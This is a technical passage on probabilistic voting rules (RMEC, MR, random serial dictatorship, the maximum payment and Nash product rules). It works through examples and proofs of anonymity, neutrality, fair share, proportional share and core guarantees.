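The same three ballots show that MR is not monotonic, although Aziz states that it is. Aziz and Stursberg call a rule monotonic if an alternative's probability never falls when a voter moves it up her ballot and leaves the order of the others unchanged. If voter 2 breaks her tie in favor of a, her ballot becomes a, b, {c,d}, e. Then b is in no top set except voter 1's, so voter 1 splits her share between a and c alone. The probability of a falls from 5/9 to 1/2.

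Under RMEC, the same change raises a's probability from 1/2 to 2/3. Voter 2 now ranks c third instead of second, so a's rank vector becomes better than c's and voter 1 gives her whole share to a. RSD still gives 1/2 to each. The reverse change also undermines Aziz's claim about false ballots under MR, because a voter who truly prefers a to b would gain by reporting a tie.

### Dividing a tie or giving it to the winner

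The rules can also differ when no alternative dominates another, as on these ballots:

- Voter 1: {a,b}, c
- Voters 2 and 3: c, a, b
- Voter 4: c, b, a

All three rules give c the 3/4 that voters 2, 3 and 4 control. They divide voter 1's quarter differently:

| Rule | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMEC | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| MR | 3/16 | 1/16 | 3/4 |
| RSD | 1/6 | 1/12 | 3/4 |

RMEC gives the whole quarter to a because a has more second places than b. RSD divides it between a and b two to one, as in the earlier four-voter profile. MR holds a second round in which each of the four voters controls an equal part of the quarter. Voters 2 and 3 choose a, and voter 4 chooses b. Voter 1 is indifferent, so her part goes to a, which has the higher score, and the quarter is divided three to one in favor of a.

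Voter 4 therefore keeps some influence over voter 1's tie under MR but none under RMEC. This makes no difference to voter 1, who likes a and b equally.

### Groups first or places first

MR and RMEC both use counts over the whole electorate to choose among a voter's favourites, but they use the lower places at different stages. MR fixes the total for each group of alternatives from the top sets alone, then uses the lower places to divide that total. RMEC compares all the places before it divides anything, so a voter's lower places can move other voters' shares from one group to another.

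This gives RMEC a sensitivity of its own, as three voters and an unpopular alternative x show:

- Voter 1: {a,c}, x
- Voter 2: a, x, c
- Voter 3: c, a, x

Every voter prefers a to x. Alternatives a and c have two first places each, but a's other place is second and c's is third. Under RMEC, voter 1 therefore gives her whole share to a, and the lottery is 2/3 a + 1/3 c. Without x, c moves up to second place on voter 2's ballot, so a and c have equal rank vectors and each gets probability 1/2.

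MR gives a and c 1/2 each whether or not x is on the ballots. Each is in two top sets, so voter 1 splits her share between them in the first round. The smallest sets are {a} and {c}, and no later round can move weight from one to the other.

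## Anonymity and neutrality: equal treatment of voters and of alternatives

RMEC, MR and RSD all satisfy anonymity and neutrality, though they can return three different lotteries for the same ballots. A rule that satisfies both conditions cannot use the names of voters or alternatives.

### The definitions

A profile R lists one ballot for each of the n voters, and p_R(x) is the probability that a rule assigns to alternative x at R. A permutation is a rearrangement of items that may leave some or all of them in place.

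A permutation π of the voters passes the ballots around. In the new profile πR, voter π(i) submits the ballot that voter i submitted in R. A rule is anonymous if this never changes the lottery:

$$p_{\pi R}(x) \;=\; p_R(x) \quad \text{for all } R,\ \pi \text{ and } x.$$

A permutation σ of the alternatives renames them. In the new profile σR, every ballot has σ(x) where it had x. A rule is neutral if the probabilities move with the names:

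$$p_{\sigma R}(\sigma(x)) \;=\; p_R(x) \quad \text{for all } R,\ \sigma \text{ and } x.$$

For example, suppose voter 1 submits {a,b}, c and voter 2 submits c, a, b. RMEC returns 1/2 a + 1/2 c. If we rename a as b, b as c, and c as a, voter 1's ballot becomes {b,c}, a and voter 2's becomes a, b, c. Neutrality then requires the lottery 1/2 b + 1/2 a. RMEC returns this lottery because b's rank vector is better than c's, so b gets voter 1's share.

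### Why every equal-contribution rule passes

Aziz and colleagues state that RMEC and all the other equal-contribution rules are anonymous and neutral, but they don't write out the proof, which takes only a few steps.

For anonymity, suppose the voters pass their ballots around.

1. The number of ballots that put x in place j stays the same, because the pile of ballots is the same.
2. Every alternative therefore keeps its score.
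3. A ballot's contribution depends only on its top set and on the scores, so each ballot still sends 1/n to the same alternatives in the same parts.
4. The probability of x is the sum of these contributions, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

For neutrality, suppose σ renames the alternatives.

1. On each ballot, σ(x) now stands in the place where x stood, so σ(x) has the score that x had.
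2. If voter i's top set was T, it is now σ(T), the set of new names of the alternatives in T.
3. Her best-scoring favourites were F(i) and are now σ(F(i)), which has the same number of members.
4. So she now gives σ(x) exactly what she gave x, namely 1/(n|F(i)|) or nothing. Adding up over the voters gives the neutrality equation.

The argument relies on the scores depending only on the places an alternative occupies and on n and m, which reshuffling doesn't change. It works for both RMEC's steep weights and evenly spaced weights. It also works for each round of MR, because renaming the alternatives in the voters' sets of favourites renames them in the smallest intersections too.

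### Small changes that fail

Either property is easy to lose by accident. Suppose a programmer avoids splitting shares by giving each voter's whole share to the alphabetically first of her best-scoring favourites. In the five-voter example, every voter ties a with f, but voter 3's whole 1/5 would go to a and none to f. Swapping the names a and f leaves all five ballots unchanged, so the program would again give the 1/5 to a, whereas neutrality requires it to go to f.

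Anonymity fails most obviously if some voter, say the chair of a committee, controls more than 1/n of the probability. It can also fail when all the shares are equal. Take these ballots:

- Voter 1: {a,b}
- Voter 2: a, b
- Voter 3: b, a

RMEC returns 1/2 a + 1/2 b because a and b have the same rank vector. If voter 2 is the chair and her ballot counts twice in the scores but not in the shares, a has three first places and b has two. Voter 1's third of the probability therefore goes to a, and the lottery is 2/3 a + 1/3 b. If voters 2 and 3 exchange ballots, it becomes 1/3 a + 2/3 b. The chair's own share is still one third, but she also determines where voter 1's third goes.

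Both mistakes resemble accepted ways of breaking ties in rules that must name one winner. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) describes the two usual methods. One uses a ranking of the alternatives fixed in advance, which violates neutrality, and the other uses the ballot of a fixed voter, which violates anonymity.

### What a single winner cannot do

In Brandt's example, one voter ranks a above b and the other ranks b above a. No rule that always picks a single winner can satisfy both anonymity and neutrality here. Suppose a rule satisfying both chose a. If we swap the names a and b on both ballots, the winner must become b by neutrality. But the swap only exchanges the two voters' ballots, so by anonymity the winner must still be a. The same contradiction follows if the rule chose b.

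The problem is worse when ballots can contain ties. If every voter is indifferent among all the alternatives, renaming the alternatives leaves every ballot unchanged, so a neutral rule can't single out one alternative. This argument doesn't require anonymity, and it holds for any number of voters and two or more alternatives. Therefore, no deterministic single-winner rule is neutral on the ballots that the equal-contribution rules accept.

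A lottery can give all the alternatives the same probability. Aziz describes randomization as a common way to regain fairness ex ante (before the draw). After the draw, one of the two opposed voters still gets her worse alternative. When the weights are shares of time or money, there is no draw, and the outcome itself treats voters and alternatives equally.

### Moulin's condition for strict ballots

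On strict ballots a single winner is sometimes possible. Hervé Moulin worked out exactly when, and his 1983 book contains two conditions that are easy to mix up. Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *Anonymous and neutral majority rules*, state both with page references:

- An anonymous and neutral single-winner rule exists exactly when m is not a sum of divisors of n greater than 1. The sum may have one term or several, and may repeat a divisor.
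- One that also never chooses an alternative which all voters rank below some other exists exactly when n and m! have no common divisor greater than 1. In other words, no whole number from 2 to m divides n.

The gap between the two is large, as a few values of n show.

| Voters | m for which an anonymous and neutral single-winner rule exists | m for which an efficient one exists |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | every odd number from 3 up | none |
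| 5 | every number from 2 up that is not a multiple of 5 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | none | none |
| 15 | 2, 4, 7 | 2 |

To see why a sum of divisors causes trouble, take n = 6 and m = 5 = 2 + 3. Put a and b in one group and c, d and e in another, and rotate each group by one step from each voter to the next:

- Voter 1: a, b, c, d, e
- Voter 2: b, a, d, e, c
- Voter 3: a, b, e, c, d
- Voter 4: b, a, c, d, e
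- Voter 5: a, b, d, e, c
- Voter 6: b, a, e, c, d

Swapping a with b and renaming c as d, d as e, and e as c turns voter 1's ballot into voter 2's, voter 2's into voter 3's, and so on until voter 6's turns into voter 1's. The pile of ballots is unchanged, but every alternative has a new name. Whichever alternative a rule chose before the renaming, anonymity would require it to choose the same one afterward, while neutrality would require a different one. The construction works because the two cycles of names have lengths 2 and 3, which both divide 6, so six renamings return every alternative to its original name.

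Moulin set the first condition as a problem, with hints. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) contains a full proof that uses permutation groups. The other direction relies on the fact that a renaming that moves any alternative changes every strict ballot. Suppose g renamings, including the one that changes nothing, preserve the pile of ballots. The n ballots then fall into batches of g, so g divides n. The alternatives fall into groups whose members the renamings carry into one another, and the size of each group divides g and hence n. If m is not a sum of divisors of n greater than 1, at least one group has a single member. None of the g renamings moves that alternative, so a rule can choose it without violating neutrality.

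An anonymous and neutral rule can still choose badly. The condition allows such a rule for two voters and three alternatives, but if the ballots are a, b, c and b, a, c, exchanging a and b leaves the pile unchanged, so the rule must choose c, which both voters rank last. This is typical. *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited* (Ozkes and Sanver, 2020) reports Campbell and Kelly's result that when m is larger than the smallest prime divisor of n, rules of this kind are forced to choose alternatives from the bottom half of every voter's ballot. Moulin's second condition is meant to exclude such choices.

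Ozkes and Sanver also show how to find a winner when the second condition holds. Their procedure keeps the alternatives with the most first places, deletes the others from the ballots, and counts again, until all the remaining alternatives have equally many first places. If k remain, each has n/k first places, so k divides n. When no number from 2 to m divides n, k must be 1. If some number d from 2 to m does divide n, one can construct a profile by rotating d alternatives through the top d places of the ballots and listing the rest below in a fixed order. Anonymity, neutrality and efficiency then force a tie among exactly those d alternatives. With 12 voters and five alternatives, for example, some profiles force a two-way tie, others a three-way tie, and others a four-way tie.

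A lottery can satisfy both conditions in full, but a rule that must pick a single winner has to weaken one of them. *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2015) weakens anonymity by dividing the voters into subcommittees and requiring equal treatment only within each. If ballots are strict rankings, putting one voter, such as a president, in a subcommittee of her own is enough to remove the conflict. The conflict arises when renaming the alternatives and then exchanging ballots among voters gives back the original profile. Since the president's ballot can't be exchanged, the renaming would have to leave her ranking unchanged, which is impossible unless every alternative keeps its name. Ozkes and Sanver instead weaken neutrality, requiring only that each alternative win at the same number of profiles.

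### How little the two conditions demand

Anonymity and neutrality do not guarantee that a voter has any influence or gets a fair share of the probability. The uniform lottery, which gives every alternative 1/m whatever the ballots are, satisfies both. So does a perverse rule that splits each voter's 1/n equally among her last choices. Choosing the alternative with the best rank vector, breaking ties by a fair draw, also satisfies both, though it can leave a minority with nothing.

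We can make any rule pass by averaging. Start with an arbitrary rule p, apply it to every version of the profile that one can get by reshuffling voters and renaming alternatives, translate the names back, and take the mean:

$$\bar p_R(x) \;=\; \frac{1}{n!\,m!}\sum_{\pi}\sum_{\sigma} p_{\sigma\pi R}(\sigma(x)).$$

If the voters exchange ballots, the sum contains the same terms in a different order, so the average is anonymous. If we rename the alternatives by a permutation τ, each term for σ becomes a term for στ (τ followed by σ). Because στ runs through all the permutations as σ does, the average is also neutral.

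How sensible the result is depends on the original rule. A rule that always chooses alternative a becomes the uniform lottery. On strict ballots, a dictatorship by voter 1 becomes random dictatorship. The faulty program that broke ties alphabetically becomes RMEC, because under a random renaming each of a voter's best-scoring favourites is equally likely to come first in the alphabet. Splitting a share equally is thus the same as drawing lots for the whole share and averaging over the possible draws.

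A serial dictatorship with a fixed order of voters is neutral if it splits the weight equally among the alternatives left at the end, but it favours the voters at the front. RSD is anonymous because it averages over all n! orders, which removes that advantage. There are 3,628,800 orders with 10 voters and more than 2 × 10^18 with 20. RMEC needs no such averaging, because its rank vectors do not depend on the order of the voters.

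### When neutrality forces an equal split

Equal splitting is sufficient for neutrality but rarely necessary. Anonymity and neutrality together require two alternatives to have the same probability only when some renaming of the alternatives turns one into the other and leaves the collection of ballots unchanged. In the profile {a,b}; a, b; b, a, swapping a and b is such a renaming, so each must get 1/2. With the three ballots a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, each alternative must get 1/3, because renaming a as b, b as c, and c as a only changes which voter casts which ballot.

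Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves a general result of this kind that covers elections, chess tournaments and sports leagues. Two tied competitors are inseparable when a symmetry of all the available information maps one to the other. Every other tie can in principle be broken without favouring any competitor by name.

RMEC leaves some of these breakable ties in place, because rank vectors discard information. Add one voter to the three-ballot cycle:

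- Voter 1: {a,b}, c
- Voter 2: a, b, c
- Voter 3: c, a, b
- Voter 4: b, c, a

Alternatives a and b both have the rank vector (2, 1, 1), so voter 1 splits her quarter equally between them and the lottery is 3/8 a + 3/8 b + 1/4 c. No symmetry maps a to b, because voters 2 and 3 prefer a to b and only voter 4 prefers b to a. A rule that used this majority to break ties between rank vectors would give voter 1's whole quarter to a, making the lottery 1/2 a + 1/4 b + 1/4 c. That rule would treat names equally here too.

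RSD doesn't split the quarter equally either. If voter 1 comes first in the random order, the next voter picks a in two cases out of three, so a gets 5/12 in total, b gets 1/3 and c gets 1/4. All three lotteries are compatible with both conditions. RMEC's equal split at this profile favours simplicity, and someone who thinks the majority preference between a and b should matter can object to it without rejecting neutrality.

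### Copies of an alternative

Neutrality compares profiles with the same alternatives under different names. It says nothing about what should happen when somebody adds an alternative, even an exact copy of an existing one. Take the three ballots from before, {a,b}; a, b; and b, a, and add b′, which every voter ties with b:

- Voter 1: {a,b,b′}
- Voter 2: a, {b,b′}
- Voter 3: {b,b′}, a

All three alternatives have two first places and one second place. Under RMEC, voter 1 now gives 1/9 to each. Alternative a falls from 1/2 to 4/9, and b and b′ together rise to 5/9. Voter 2 loses from this and voter 3 gains, though nobody's opinion has changed. If the ballots list k identical versions of b, the probability of a is

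$$\frac13+\frac13\cdot\frac{1}{k+1},$$

which is about 0.37 for k = 9 and approaches 1/3 as k grows.

A group could exploit slightly worse versions of a project under MR, but these versions have no effect under RMEC. An exact copy, however, has the same rank vector as the original, so whenever the original receives part of a voter's share, the copy does too. MR has the same weakness and returns the same lottery here. RSD does not have this weakness. In every order of the voters, all voters rank the alternatives left at the end equally, so copies can only divide what their original would have received alone.

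On approval ballots, the conditional utilitarian rule gives each voter's share to the most widely approved of her approved alternatives. The effect of adding b′ depends on how the rule splits a share when several alternatives tie. Aziz and colleagues' informal description splits it evenly among the tied alternatives, as RMEC does, but their formal definition averages over the distinct sets of voters that those alternatives satisfy. The three ballots with b′ have only two levels, so we can read them as approval ballots. Both b and b′ satisfy voters 1 and 3, while a satisfies voters 1 and 2, so there are two distinct sets. Under the formal definition, voter 1 therefore gives 1/6 to a and 1/6 to b and b′ together, and a keeps its 1/2.

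So this rule and RMEC are certain to agree on approval ballots only when no two alternatives have exactly the same approvers. Aziz and colleagues say that they deliberately count copies once for a related rule, which chooses the alternatives with the most approvals overall.

RMEC could adopt the same repair. Each voter would group her best-scoring favourites, putting two in the same group if every voter ranks them equally. She would then split her share equally among the groups and split each group's part among its members. The new rule would still be anonymous and neutral, but it would protect only against exact copies. Two versions of a project with the same rank vector would fall into separate groups if at least one voter ranked one above the other.

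### Testing a program

Anyone who has programmed one of these rules can test both properties. To test anonymity, she runs the program on a profile, swaps two voters' ballots, runs it again, and checks that the lottery is the same. To test neutrality, she swaps the names of two alternatives on every ballot and checks that their probabilities have swapped and the others have not changed.

To test a program for anonymity and neutrality, it is enough to swap neighbours on the list of voters (1 with 2, 2 with 3 and so on) and neighbours on the list of names, rather than try all n! orders of voters and all m! renamings. This takes (n − 1) + (m − 1) comparisons for each profile. Any permutation is a sequence of such swaps, so if every voter swap leaves the lottery unchanged and every name swap only exchanges the two alternatives' probabilities, the program passes for all permutations. The test must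 cover every profile of the given size, because each swap after the first starts from the profile that the previous swap produced, and the program could fail there.

Checking every profile is feasible for four voters and four alternatives. Each voter has 75 possible ballots, of which 1 ties all the alternatives, 14 have two places, 36 have three and 24 have four. Four voters can therefore submit 75^4 = 31,640,625 profiles. Swapping each of the three pairs of neighbouring voters in every profile gives 94,921,875 comparisons, half of them redundant because each pair of profiles is compared twice.

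If the program passes, the order of the voters no longer matters, and neutrality needs checking only on the different piles of four ballots. Their number is

$$\binom{75+4-1}{4} \;=\; 1{,}426{,}425.$$

If the rule is also neutral, profiles that differ only in the names of the alternatives are interchangeable. Counting interchangeable profiles as one leaves 60,865, by Burnside's lemma. Any other property that doesn't depend on names, such as SD-efficiency, then needs testing only on these.

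The arithmetic should use exact fractions. With floating-point numbers, adding the same values in a different order can change the last digit, which would make a correct program seem to violate anonymity. Another common error is using a built-in function that returns only the first of several equal maxima, which breaks ties by position on the list. Testing the profile in which every voter ranks all m alternatives equally reveals this error, because each alternative must then receive probability 1/m.

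A program that passes at this size may still fail with five voters. It may also compute the wrong rule. For example, a program that reads every ballot in reverse order will pass all the comparisons but give each voter's share to her lowest-ranked alternatives.

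## What each voter and each group is guaranteed

The uniform lottery satisfies anonymity and neutrality even though it ignores the ballots. Equal-contribution rules guarantee each voter that one of her favourites wins with probability at least 1/n, whatever the other voters do, because her 1/n share always goes to alternatives in her own top set. These shares add up, so for any group of k voters, the winner is a favourite of at least one member with probability at least k/n. But the rules don't help a group agree on where to put its shares, and on some ballots nearly half the electorate could do many times better by coordinating them.

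### Fair share

Fair share requires a lottery to give every voter at least 1/n of the highest expected utility any lottery could give her. Aziz and colleagues adapt the condition from earlier work on approval ballots, where a voter's utility is the probability that the lottery picks an alternative she approves.

Ranked ballots don't set a scale for utility, so let voter i's top set, T_i, be worth 1 to her and her last place 0. Fair share then holds exactly when p(T_i) ≥ 1/n for every voter. If p(T_i) is at least 1/n, her expected utility is at least 1/n under every utility function that fits her ballot. If p(T_i) is smaller, her expected utility falls below 1/n under some utility function that fits her ballot and makes everything below her top set nearly worthless to her.

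Every equal-contribution rule satisfies this guarantee by construction, but other well-known rules don't. For example, when one alternative beats every other in majority votes, maximal lotteries give it all the probability, so a voter who ranks it last gets nothing.

### Proportional share

Proportional share extends the idea to every group S of voters:

$$p\Bigl(\bigcup_{i\in S}T_i\Bigr)\;\ge\;\frac{|S|}{n}.$$

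Under an equal-contribution rule, each voter in S places her 1/n inside her own top set, and so inside the union of the group's top sets. These contributions add up to |S|/n, and voters outside the group can only add to the total. This proof covers the whole family because it doesn't depend on the scores. MR also qualifies, because its later rounds never move weight into or out of a voter's top set. RSD qualifies because a member of S comes first in the random order with probability |S|/n, and the winner is then in her top set.

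A group sometimes gets no more than this bound. In the earlier example with six alternatives, voters 2 and 3 have the top sets {b,d} and {a,e,f}. RMEC gives these five alternatives a total of 2/5 and gives the remaining 3/5 to c, which both voters rank last.

Duddy (2015), in *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences*, proposed proportional share for approval ballots, arguing that fair share alone permits unfair rules. In an example from Airiau and colleagues, nine voters rank a above b and one ranks b above a. The lottery 1/2 a + 1/2 b gives everyone far more than her fair share of 1/10, yet the nine together have no more influence than the one. Proportional share allows only 9/10 a + 1/10 b. On strict ballots, it always requires random dictatorship, because an alternative ranked first by k of the n voters must get at least k/n, and these minimums add up to 1.

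For a group with mixed tastes, the guarantee applies to the union of the members' top sets, so it ensures only a fair chance that at least one member likes the outcome. Duddy proves that an anonymous, neutral and strategyproof rule can satisfy this guarantee (proportional sharing) and be efficient as a lottery only if there are at most four voters or at most three alternatives.

### Tracing each voter's share

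A treasurer who divides a budget may want to show each voter where her share went. A lottery p is decomposable if this is possible, that is, if there are individual lotteries p^1, …, p^n such that

$$p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p^i \qquad\text{and}\qquad p^i(x)=0\ \text{ whenever } x\notin T_i.$$

In *Funding Public Projects* (2020), Brandl, Brandt, Greger and colleagues use the term to mean that each person's contribution is spent only on projects she approves. Their stronger version, the one that suits ranked ballots, allows only her most-preferred projects. The equal-contribution rules satisfy it automatically because the algorithm builds the lottery from such contributions.

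Decomposability is equivalent to proportional share. The proof above shows that decomposability implies proportional share. For the converse, suppose each voter has 1/n of the probability to distribute among her favourites, and each alternative x can receive at most p(x). By a standard theorem on flows, the voters can distribute all of it unless some group has more than its members' favourites can receive in total. Proportional share rules out such a group, so p is decomposable.

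Decomposability is a weak condition. Suppose voter 1 ranks a and b equally and voter 2 prefers a to b. The lottery 3/4 a + 1/4 b is wasteful but still decomposable. The lottery 1/2 a + 1/2 b is also decomposable, with voter 1 giving her whole share to b.

### Why the uniform lottery can't be a minimum for everyone

Another natural guarantee is that every voter finds the outcome at least as good, by stochastic dominance, as the uniform lottery, which gives each of the m alternatives probability 1/m. RMEC doesn't guarantee this. If one voter submits a, b, c and the other submits c, b, a, RMEC returns 1/2 a + 1/2 c. The first voter would prefer the uniform lottery if she values b above the midpoint of her values for a and c.

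Aziz and colleagues show that no rule can offer this guarantee and also reward every extra voter strictly. By a strict reward they mean that joining the election always gets a voter an SD-better lottery than staying away, unless no lottery could be better for her than the one she gets by abstaining. The proof uses three ballots:

- Voter 1: a, b, c
- Voter 2: c, b, a
- Voter 3: a, b, c

Suppose first that only voters 1 and 2 take part. The uniform guarantee for voter 1 requires p(a) ≥ 1/3 and p(a) + p(b) ≥ 2/3, so c gets at most 1/3. The guarantee for voter 2 requires p(c) ≥ 1/3 and p(c) + p(b) ≥ 2/3, so a gets at most 1/3. The lottery must therefore be uniform. When voter 3 joins, the same inequalities apply, so the lottery stays uniform. The rule has therefore failed to reward her for joining, although she would prefer a for certain.

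The argument works for any number of alternatives and extra voters. Whenever two voters submit exactly opposite strict ballots, the uniform guarantee forces every alternative to have equal probability. If 99 voters submit a, b, c and one submits c, b, a, each alternative still gets 1/3. Fair share guarantees the lone voter's favourite only 1/100, so the other 99 ballots can still affect the lottery.

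### Approval ballots and groups that could pool

The limits of proportional share are easiest to see on approval ballots. On these ballots, voter i's utility from a lottery p, written u_i(p), is the total probability of the alternatives she approves. RMEC gives each voter's share to the most widely approved of the alternatives she approves. It coincides with the conditional utilitarian rule except when there are exact copies.

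Voters with identical ballots do well under this rule. The union of their top sets is just their common top set, so each of them gets utility at least |S|/n. The rule also protects separate camps from each other. Aziz and colleagues prove in *Fair mixing* that if camps of voters approve disjoint sets of alternatives, the rule treats each camp as if it were voting alone and then scales the result by the camp's fraction of the electorate. (With longer ballots, RMEC preserves only each camp's total, because one camp's lower places can decide how another camp's shares are divided.)

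The difficulty arises when tastes overlap. Take this profile:

- Voter 1: {d}
- Voter 2: {c,d}
- Voter 3: {a,b}
- Voter 4: {a,c}
- Voter 5: {b,d}

Alternative d has three approvals, and a, b and c have two each. Voters 1, 2 and 5 give their shares to d. Voter 3 splits hers between a and b, and voter 4 splits hers between a and c. The lottery is 1/5 a + 1/10 b + 1/10 c + 3/5 d.

Voters 3 and 4 both approve a. If they both put their shares on a, each would have utility 2/5 from those shares alone, but the rule gives them only 3/10 each. The outcome still satisfies proportional share for these two voters, because the union {a,b,c} gets the required 2/5.

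Aziz and colleagues introduce two stronger conditions that do count what a group could gain by pooling. Average fair share applies to every group S whose members all approve some common alternative:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}u_i(p)\;\ge\;\frac{|S|}{n}.$$

The right-hand side is what each member would get if the group put all its shares on the common alternative and nobody else contributed to it. Voters 3 and 4 average 0.3, but the condition requires 0.4.

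The core applies to all groups, including those with no common alternative. A group S can object to p if it can find a lottery q such that

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,u_i(q)\;\ge\;u_i(p)\quad\text{for every } i\in S,$$

with a strict inequality for at least one member. A lottery is in the core if no group can object. Here voters 3 and 4 can object by choosing q = a, which gives each of them 2/5 instead of 3/10.

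In this profile, only the lottery 2/5 a + 3/5 d satisfies average fair share. If a, b, c and d also stand for the probabilities, the condition for voters 3 and 4 is 2a + b + c ≥ 4/5, and the condition for voters 1, 2 and 5, who share d, is 3d + b + c ≥ 9/5. Adding the two gives 2 + d ≥ 13/5, so d is at least 3/5. The other three probabilities then add up to at most 2/5, so the first condition can hold only if a = 2/5, which leaves d = 3/5 and b = c = 0.

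The table compares the voters' utilities under this lottery with those under the conditional utilitarian rule and RSD. RSD returns 1/5 a + 1/6 b + 1/6 c + 7/15 d.

| Voter | Ballot | Conditional utilitarian | RSD | 2/5 a + 3/5 d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {d} | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 2 | {c,d} | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 3 | {a,b} | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 4 | {a,c} | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 5 | {b,d} | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

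Average fair share helps voters 3 and 4 but hurts voters 2 and 5, who lose the probability that voters 3 and 4 had been putting on b and c. RSD gives voters 3 and 4 more than the conditional utilitarian rule does, but still too little. It also leaves voters 1, 2 and 5 with an average of 0.58, below the 0.6 they are due.

Neither average fair share nor membership in the core implies the other. On the ballots {a}; {a,b}; {b}; {c}, the lottery 7/20 a + 7/20 b + 3/10 c satisfies average fair share. It isn't in the core, because the first three voters can pool their 3/4 of the probability and put 3/8 on each of a and b, which raises the utility of all three.

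Conversely, a lottery can be in the core but fail average fair share. An example is the lottery 1/5 a + 3/20 b + 3/20 c + 1/2 d for the ballots {a}; {a,b,c}; {b,d}; {c,d}; {d}. Voters 1 and 2 have an average utility of 0.35, but average fair share requires 0.4. Voter 2 would not join voter 1 in an objection, because she already has utility 0.5 and the pair could put only 0.4 on a. No other group can object either. The results differ because an objection needs every member's consent, while average fair share uses the group's average utility, in which one member's gain can offset another's loss.

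### Recounting after each payment

Voters 3 and 4 in the worked profile divide their shares because a, b and c have equal support. But b's other supporter, voter 5, and c's other supporter, voter 2, both give their shares to d, so only a has two supporters whose shares are still available.

The maximum payment rule takes this into account. Each voter starts with 1/n, and the rule repeats three steps until everyone has paid:

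1. Count each alternative's supporters among the voters who have not yet paid.
2. Choose the alternative with the most such supporters.
3. Let all of them pay their full 1/n to it.

In the worked profile, voters 1, 2 and 5 give their shares of probability to d. Of the two remaining voters, both support a, one supports b and one supports c. Alternative a gets 2/5, so the lottery is 2/5 a + 3/5 d, as average fair share requires.

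*Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (Aziz, Lederer, Lu and colleagues) gives a larger example of the rule. Four voters approve {a,b}, four approve {a}, two approve {b,c}, one approves {c,d} and one approves {d}. First a receives 8/12. Among the remaining four voters, c has three supporters and b has two, so c gets 3/12 and d gets the last 1/12. Half of the electorate approves b, yet b gets nothing. The conditional utilitarian rule would give b 2/12, because the two {b,c} voters would give their shares to b, which has six approvals to c's three. Then c would receive only the {c,d} voter's share.

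Their version breaks ties alphabetically, which violates neutrality. Averaging the results over all orders of the names would restore neutrality and preserve any guarantee like average fair share, since such guarantees are linear inequalities in the probabilities.

If we applied the maximum payment rule only to the top sets of ranked ballots, it could give a voter's share to a dominated alternative, just as a single round of MR can.

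### Maximising the product of utilities

The Nash product rule chooses the lottery that maximises the product u_1(p) × … × u_n(p). A voter with utility 0 would make the product 0, so the rule gives every voter positive utility. In the worked profile, the product for a lottery on a and d alone is a²d³, which is largest when a has probability 2/5 and d has probability 3/5.

To check that b and c should get nothing, we can use the condition that characterises a maximum. For every alternative x,

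$$\sum_{i\,:\,x\in T_i}\frac{1}{u_i(p)}\;\le\;n,$$

with equality if p(x) is positive. The sum measures how fast the logarithm of the product grows as we add weight to x, so no alternative outside the lottery may offer a better return than those inside it. For a the sum is 2 × 5/2 = 5, and for d it is 3 × 5/3 = 5. For b and c it is 5/2 + 5/3, about 4.2, so moving weight to either would lower the product.

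Both group guarantees follow from this inequality. If all members of S approve x, their terms 1/u_i(p) add up to at most n. By Cauchy's inequality, the sum of their utilities times the sum of these terms is at least |S|². Their utilities therefore add up to at least |S|²/n, as average fair share requires. For the core, we average the inequality over the alternatives, weighted by their probabilities in any other lottery q. The ratios u_i(q)/u_i(p) then add up to at most n over all voters. If S could object with q, each member's ratio would be at least n/|S| and at least one would be larger, so the total would exceed n.

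The Nash product rule is also decomposable. Let voter i divide her 1/n among her approved alternatives in proportion to their probabilities, so that x gets p(x)/(n u_i(p)) from her. By the equality above, the contributions to x add up to p(x). This suggests a way for voters to reach the lottery by themselves. *Funding Public Projects*, by Brandl and colleagues, analyses a process in which every voter repeatedly redistributes her share in proportion to what her approved alternatives currently receive, and this converges to the Nash lottery. In the worked profile, an even split gives 0.20 a + 0.20 b + 0.20 c + 0.40 d. One adjustment changes these probabilities to about 0.20, 0.17, 0.17 and 0.47, and the next to about 0.22, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.49.

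The rule is harder to explain to voters than the maximum payment rule, and its exact probabilities can be irrational.

### How badly a group can fare

In the worked profile, voters 3 and 4 get three quarters of what average fair share requires. The shortfall can be much larger with more voters. A lottery satisfies average fair share within a factor α if multiplying every voter's utility by α would satisfy all the inequalities. Any decomposable rule achieves α = n, because every voter's utility is at least 1/n and average fair share never requires a group's average utility to exceed 1.

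Aziz, Lederer, Lu and colleagues show that the conditional utilitarian rule can come close to half of this worst case. For an even number of voters n, let k = n/2 − 1 and take these ballots:

- k core voters, where voter i approves {x_i, y}
- k decoy voters, who all approve {z, x_1, …, x_k}
- two voters who approve {z}

Alternative z has k + 2 approvals, each x_i has k + 1, and y has k. The decoy voters and the last two voters all give their shares to z. Each core voter gives her share to her private alternative x_i because it has one more approval than y. But the decoy voters, who supply nearly all of x_i's approvals, give it no probability. Each core voter therefore gets utility 1/n, while the group could have had k/n each by giving all their shares to y. The rule misses both average fair share and the core by a factor of k.

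With 100 voters, 49 of them each get utility 0.01 instead of the 0.49 they are due. No two alternatives in this example have the same approvers, so RMEC returns the same lottery, as do MR and every other equal-contribution rule. The maximum payment rule avoids this problem. After the other voters' shares have gone to z, y has k supporters whose shares are still unassigned and each x_i has only one, so y gets all k shares.

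The maximum payment rule always achieves more than half of what average fair share requires. Let S be a group whose members all approve y, listed in the order in which they pay. When the t-th member pays for an alternative, at least |S| − t + 1 members of S still had their shares at the start of that round. The chosen alternative had at least as many paying supporters as y, so the lottery gives at least (|S| − t + 1)/n to an alternative she approves. The average over the group is therefore at least (|S| + 1)/(2n), which is more than half of the required |S|/n.

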